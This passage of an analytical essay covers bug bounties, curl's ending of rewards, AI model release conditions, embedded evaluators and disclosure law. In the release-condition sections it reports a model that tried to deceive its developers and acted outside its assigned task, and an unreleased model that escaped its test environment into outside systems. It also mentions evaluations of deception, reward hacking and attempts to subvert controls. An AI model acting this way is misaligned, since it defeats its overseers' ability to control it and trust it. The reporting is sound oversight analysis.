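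Wooyun, a Chinese platform, published full details of flaws after a delay. Walshe and Simpson write that this could push organisations to fix flaws faster, but that it also caused conflicts that contributed to the platform's closure in 2016, when several members were under arrest. Vendors can benefit from more limited disclosure. Sridhar and Ng report that hunters become much more active in a programme when the company starts publishing the flaws they find.

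Rewards also give bug hunters a reason to exaggerate. According to LWN's account of a talk by curl's Stenberg, hunters label every report critical because they hope for a big payout. Arguments about the label can then delay the repair, unless the vendor fixes the flaw first.

curl did this in December 2025, with a bug in how it matched website names to security certificates. It fixed the bug on 8 December and later decided that the risk was too small for a CVE identifier. The reporter took the dispute to MITRE, which helps to run the CVE list. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and ruled in its favour on 24 June, 198 days after the repair. The argument used up the maintainers' time but didn't leave users exposed. Now that curl handles minor flaws in public, anyone can object to a rating, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*.

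### Why curl stopped paying

curl started its bounty in April 2019 and eventually confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through it, for which hunters received over $100,000. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund backed by software companies. For years, more than 15% of submissions turned out to be real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that fell below 5%, according to Stenberg. He estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of submissions were AI-generated junk, and suspected that AI had misled the authors of many others.

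The project tried other remedies first. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned users, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped only a little. Stenberg ended the rewards on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for false reports.

Money can't fully explain the flood, though. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, and found that the others' report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly.

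Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that curl received fewer reports in its first two weeks without rewards. But the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, so he couldn't tell which change had caused the drop. GitHub lacked features the team needed, and curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk reports then stopped being a problem, although almost every reporter was using AI.

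The number of reports rose anyway. By May, curl was on course to publish 30 vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, although it had stopped offering rewards after January. The bounty had led to 87 in nearly seven years. People with good AI tools were evidently willing to look for flaws in curl without being paid.

Ending the rewards may have driven away people who sent junk, but AI tools also improved during those months, so the effect on report quality is uncertain. The change didn't reduce the maintainers' work for long. In July they refused all vulnerability reports to get some rest. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while in *What the bliss taught us* (2026).

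curl could still repair a serious flaw quickly without a bounty. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw that could, under unusual conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

Other programmes have become stricter but still accept outside reports. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments and now accepts only reports that people have checked themselves and can support with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its open-source bounty in March 2026, according to iGuRu's *HackerOne stops bug bounty programs due to AI*. Google's rule is harder to defend than Nextcloud's, because a report written with AI can be correct, and curl's experience suggests that many people would hide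 their use of it.

### Paying for repairs

The Internet Bug Bounty paid only after a project had fixed the flaw and published an advisory, with 80% of the reward going to the finder and 20% to the project. This gave finders a reason to help maintainers fix the flaw, but a finder got nothing if the maintainers never fixed it, however good the report was.

The project's share was too small to pay for much work. From a $1,000 reward, it would receive $200. If only one submission in 20 is valid, checking each one takes two hours, and the repair takes three, the project would earn that $200 for 43 hours of work, or less than $5 an hour. Reversing the split, so that the project received $800, would raise that to only about $19 an hour.

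On 27 March 2026, HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty because AI-assisted research was producing findings faster than open-source projects could repair them (HackerOne, 2026). The fund had paid out more than $1.5 million since it began, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It paid finders only after a bug was repaired, but this had not given maintainers enough capacity to keep up.

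Paying for patches could help more than paying for reports. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* that very few people who report flaws to curl contribute a fix. He asks reporters to include one, since even a patch that does 80% of the job saves the team work. A project should pay only for patches it accepts, or it may get many bad patches instead of bad reports. It also needs money for reviewers.

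Outsiders can at least suggest repairs for AI products, such as removing a permission from an agent. Piao and colleagues found three AI vendors that ask for recommendations along with the report.

Vendors can also pay hunters to attack a repair before release. This might have caught the leaks that remained after Amazon restricted `find`. Suppose 4% of modified versions of a jailbreak get past a new filter. A hunter who tries 50 independent versions has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. The vendor should pay extra for each failure the hunter finds, because a flat fee for approving the repair rewards hunters for not looking hard.

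A more direct incentive would be to charge the vendor a fixed amount for every day a confirmed flaw stays open. In the worked example, a charge of $250 a day would double the vendor's daily cost of waiting and cut its best repair time from 120 days to about 85. Paying the money to the finder would reward them for a slow repair, so it would be better to put it into a fund for open-source maintenance. To avoid the charge, the vendor might reject valid reports or call a weak mitigation a fix, so an independent party would have to decide when a report is valid and when the flaw is closed.

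## Release conditions, outside assessors and legal duties

Deadlines and bounties depend on a finder who is willing to publish or wants to be paid. A vendor can also face pressure from its own rules about when it may release a model, from assessors it lets into the company, and from the law.

### When a flaw holds up a launch

A release condition is a standard that a model must meet before the company launches it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, such as hacking, before deploying it. If the capability is "Critical," safeguards must be in place during development.

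In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) lists the reported problems, which included attempts to deceive OpenAI's researchers and actions outside the assigned task. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about two months after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

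Anthropic responded to a specific known weakness that autumn by pausing the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers that block misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" the company wanted for more capable models. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, but not in response to a specific known weakness. Amodei said no incident had prompted that delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

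The cost model shows why a flaw that blocks a launch gets so much attention. In the worked example, an open flaw in a released product cost the vendor $250 a day, and the vendor's total cost was lowest when the repair took 120 days. If the same flaw instead held up a new AI model that would earn $100,000 a day, the total cost in thousands of dollars would be 3600/*t* + 100*t*, where *t* is the repair time in days. This is lowest at six days. The vendor would spend $600,000 on the repair instead of $30,000, as long as extra engineers could speed it up.

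A release condition also gives the product team a reason to want the repair. Fixing a flaw in a product that is already being sold takes time away from new features, but when the flaw is blocking a launch, fixing it is the quickest way to release them.

The companies moved staff and money when they held back their own work. Anthropic reassigned more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work that included alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment and got into outside systems, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI calls this the Hugging Face incident. It says that some of the training stopped for two weeks while it improved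 isolation, network controls and monitoring. A large training run stayed on hold until 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

These cases don't prove that companies repair flaws faster when the flaws block a launch, because neither company has published how it staffs repairs to released products. The problems were also unusually serious, so the companies might have assigned staff to them anyway.

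A release condition does not help people who use the current model, and it can make them wait longer for a fix. If a vendor plans to fix a flaw in the next model and a different problem delays that model, the flaw stays open during the delay.

A release condition also catches only the problems a company tests for, which is how the flattering version of GPT-4o was released. A condition that allowed no successful prompt injections would block every launch, because nobody knows how to meet it. A workable condition sets a limit that a good system can meet, such as a maximum success rate for a particular kind of attack.

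Some problems appear before a model is ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies are therefore starting to put conditions on earlier steps. Anthropic limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the GPT-6.1 decision became public, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases.

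### How a company can loosen its own condition

A company that loses sales while a release condition delays its launch has a reason to repair the flaw quickly, but also a reason to weaken the condition. In the example, repairing the flaw before launch costs the vendor $1.2 million, half of it in lost sales. Launching at once and never fixing the flaw would cost it about $91,000 over a year.

A company can easily weaken a release condition it wrote itself. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leadership can reject those recommendations. A board committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change.

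A company can also rewrite the whole rule. OpenAI began doing this in August 2026, shortly after finding preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking, which it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It then paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and a month later it held back GPT-6.1. These steps suggest that OpenAI wasn't rewriting the limit to make room for Astra, despite the suspicious timing, but OpenAI still sets the requirements and decides whether it has met them.

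Anthropic's release pause has the same weakness, since it lasts until Anthropic is satisfied with its own classifiers. The company could make this condition harder to loosen by announcing in advance the highest rate of high-risk jailbreaks it would accept. It already measures this rate in tests of its Constitutional Classifiers.

A partial launch can also reduce the pressure to fix a flaw quickly. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval for each customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Staging limits the harm a flaw can do, and because the request came from outside, OpenAI couldn't quietly drop it. But if the approved customers bring in half the expected sales, waiting costs the company half as much. In the example, the best repair time would rise from six days to about eight and a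 half.

Competition makes any delay harder to sustain. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose on the news. This is weak evidence that delays cost companies little, because the shares had been trading for only 11 days and the essay about the delay also contained other announcements.

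### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors can make it harder for a company to loosen its release conditions unnoticed. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but a team that receives only a model can't see how the company responds to the results. Embedded assessors work inside the company, where they can also examine its training, monitoring and internal use of models.

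Anthropic announced its arrangement with the non-profit evaluator METR in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
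| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Can the company block a report? | No, but it can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but it can redact confidential information |
| Can it delay a report? | Not stated in the announced terms | It can request a delay |
| Can assessors order a repair? | No such power announced | No such power announced |

METR's broader access at Anthropic matters because assessors with a fixed scope may miss problems outside it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. That could reveal a missing test, like the one for flattery, but a team assigned to evaluations may never see a report waiting in the security team's queue. Apollo Research's team has a wider assignment.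 According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will look for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls during training, evaluation and internal use.

The pilot is another case of a company setting itself a condition and then applying it less strictly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors. He notes that OpenAI doesn't mention Altman's pledge and presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, an AI agreement that recommends similar steps across the industry.

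Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers can assume that assessors who found nothing had looked everywhere. Johnson reports that SecureBio and Accenture are also embedded at Anthropic, but under the terms Anthropic announced in October, evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because bank examiners belong to a regulator that can order a bank to correct a problem, whereas METR can only advise and publish what it finds. Its influence is therefore much like that of an outside finder who threatens to publish, except that METR can see problems no outside finder could.

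There is some evidence that this kind of scrutiny leads to repairs. OpenAI widened the monitoring of its own AI agents after outside researchers tested that monitoring and reported gaps. The embedded arrangements are too new to show whether they speed up repairs in general. To find out, the assessors could record when they made each recommendation and when the company acted on it, then publish how many recommendations had been open for more than 90 days, without revealing the flaws.

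### The US list of exploited vulnerabilities

The best-measured legal duty to repair flaws concerns ordinary software, and it applies to customers rather than vendors. CISA keeps a public list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Each entry needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of attacks, and a clear action users can take, usually installing an update. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 22-01, issued in November 2021, ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with each listed flaw by a set date. The default was two weeks for flaws with identifiers from 2021 or later and six months for older ones. CISA can set shorter deadlines, such as the three days it allowed for SharePoint in July 2026.

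Bitsight, a company that scans the internet to rate organisations' security, found that organisations took a median of 174 days to repair flaws listed in the CISA KEV catalogue and 621 days to repair other flaws (*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, 2024).

Most of that difference may have causes other than the directive. CISA lists flaws because attackers are using them, and a company that hears about attacks has good reason to hurry even without a list. Listed flaws also have a known remedy, while some unlisted ones may not. The comparison therefore can't show whether organisations would have repaired the exploited flaws in 174 days without the list.

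Comparing organisations that have to obey the directive with those that don't have to, using only listed flaws, is more informative because it removes the difference between exploited and unexploited flaws. Bitsight found that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. If other organisations met 40% of them, for example, agencies would meet about 62%. The directive may not explain the whole gap, because agencies also get help from CISA and may differ from companies in other ways.

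CISA's own figures suggest a smaller effect. Its 2023 review reported that listed flaws were repaired an average of nine days sooner than unlisted ones, or 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems. CISA's averages don't contradict Bitsight's, because they come from different organisations and methods, but they make it hard to believe that the directive alone saves more than a year. The evidence supports the view that binding dates speed up repair moderately.

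A stronger test would follow the same flaws before and after CISA lists them, both in agencies and in companies that run the same software. If repairs speed up much more in agencies than in companies when a flaw is listed, the legal duty is probably the reason.

CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities can help with AI frameworks and tools. In May 2025, for instance, CISA added a flaw in LangFlow. The list mainly shortens the time users take to adopt a fix, and most jailbreaks can't go on it because they have no CVE identifier. A government could still use the same method for models by setting a date by which agencies must stop using a version with a serious known weakness. A legally binding date might be useful because developers are slow to stop using even retired models.

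### Duties to report and duties to fix

Laws that apply to AI vendors mostly require them to report harm or attacks. Fewer require them to repair the flaw, and none of those below sets a deadline in days.

| Law | Duty to report | Duty to fix |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerabilities, within 24 hours, since 11 September 2026 | "Without delay," from 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Reduce systemic risks; the European Commission has had powers to enforce this since 2 August 2026 |
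| EU Product Liability Directive | None | None, but the maker may owe compensation for products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | None, but large developers must follow their own published framework |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. When a vendor learns that attackers are using a flaw, it must send a first warning, followed by a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about the attacks. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available, so a vendor that never produces either never reaches that deadline. But the vendor must also inform affected users, and the authorities can do so if it doesn't, which puts some of the pressure of publicity on the vendor.

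The reporting duty begins only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw, so a researcher's private report doesn't trigger it. Cursor left the `git.exe` flaw open for seven months, and this rule would not have required the company to report it during that time unless somebody had detected an attack.

The duties that begin in December 2027 should do more for repair. Vendors will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, adopt a disclosure policy and provide a contact address for reports. Many AI vendors still have no reporting channel, so this could help more reports reach them. "Without delay" is vague, but a regulator could reasonably ask why a vendor needed seven months for a repair that competitors had already made.

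The Act will cover AI unevenly. A coding agent installed on a laptop is a software product, while a chatbot used only through a website may fall outside the Act. Prompt injections that leak data fit the Act's idea of a vulnerability fairly well, but most jailbreaks don't.

The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to test those models against attacks, reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can now evaluate a model, demand that the company reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

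These powers are the closest thing in current law to a duty to repair a model's behaviour, but they suit large dangers better than everyday flaws. A jailbreak that reliably helps with biological weapons could justify an order, but a leak from one company's mail assistant probably couldn't. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles models that the Act covers, and keeps this separate from the Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. So OpenAI could loosen its own release condition without changing its duties under EU law.

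Liability rules make vendors bear more of their customers' losses instead of ordering them to make repairs. The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The maker can also be liable for a defect caused by its failure to supply a security update within its control, so it has a direct reason to finish repairs.

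But the directive covers few of the losses in the AI cases described here. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. A company whose coding agent leaks a secret key can't claim under it, and neither can someone who loses only money to a scammer with a jailbroken chatbot. Both would need to rely on contracts or other laws.

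California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers much larger harms. Its critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but an ordinary jailbreak or data leak wouldn't count. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

SB 53 strengthens release conditions somewhat, because a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The developer may still loosen the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. For a company that would earn $100,000 a day from a launch, the maximum penalty for one violation equals only ten days of sales.

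In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to go further and proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the pace of development. One proposal would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Johnson, Amodei suggests that a federal centre could decide when a pause is warranted.

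Such a law would turn a company's release condition into a duty to fix, because the company couldn't launch until somebody else was satisfied with the repair. It would also stop competitors from gaining by skipping the repair, at least within the United States. The centre would need enough staff to check repairs promptly, or finished models would queue there as reports now do at vendors. The law would apply only before launch, so flaws found later would need a separate deadline.
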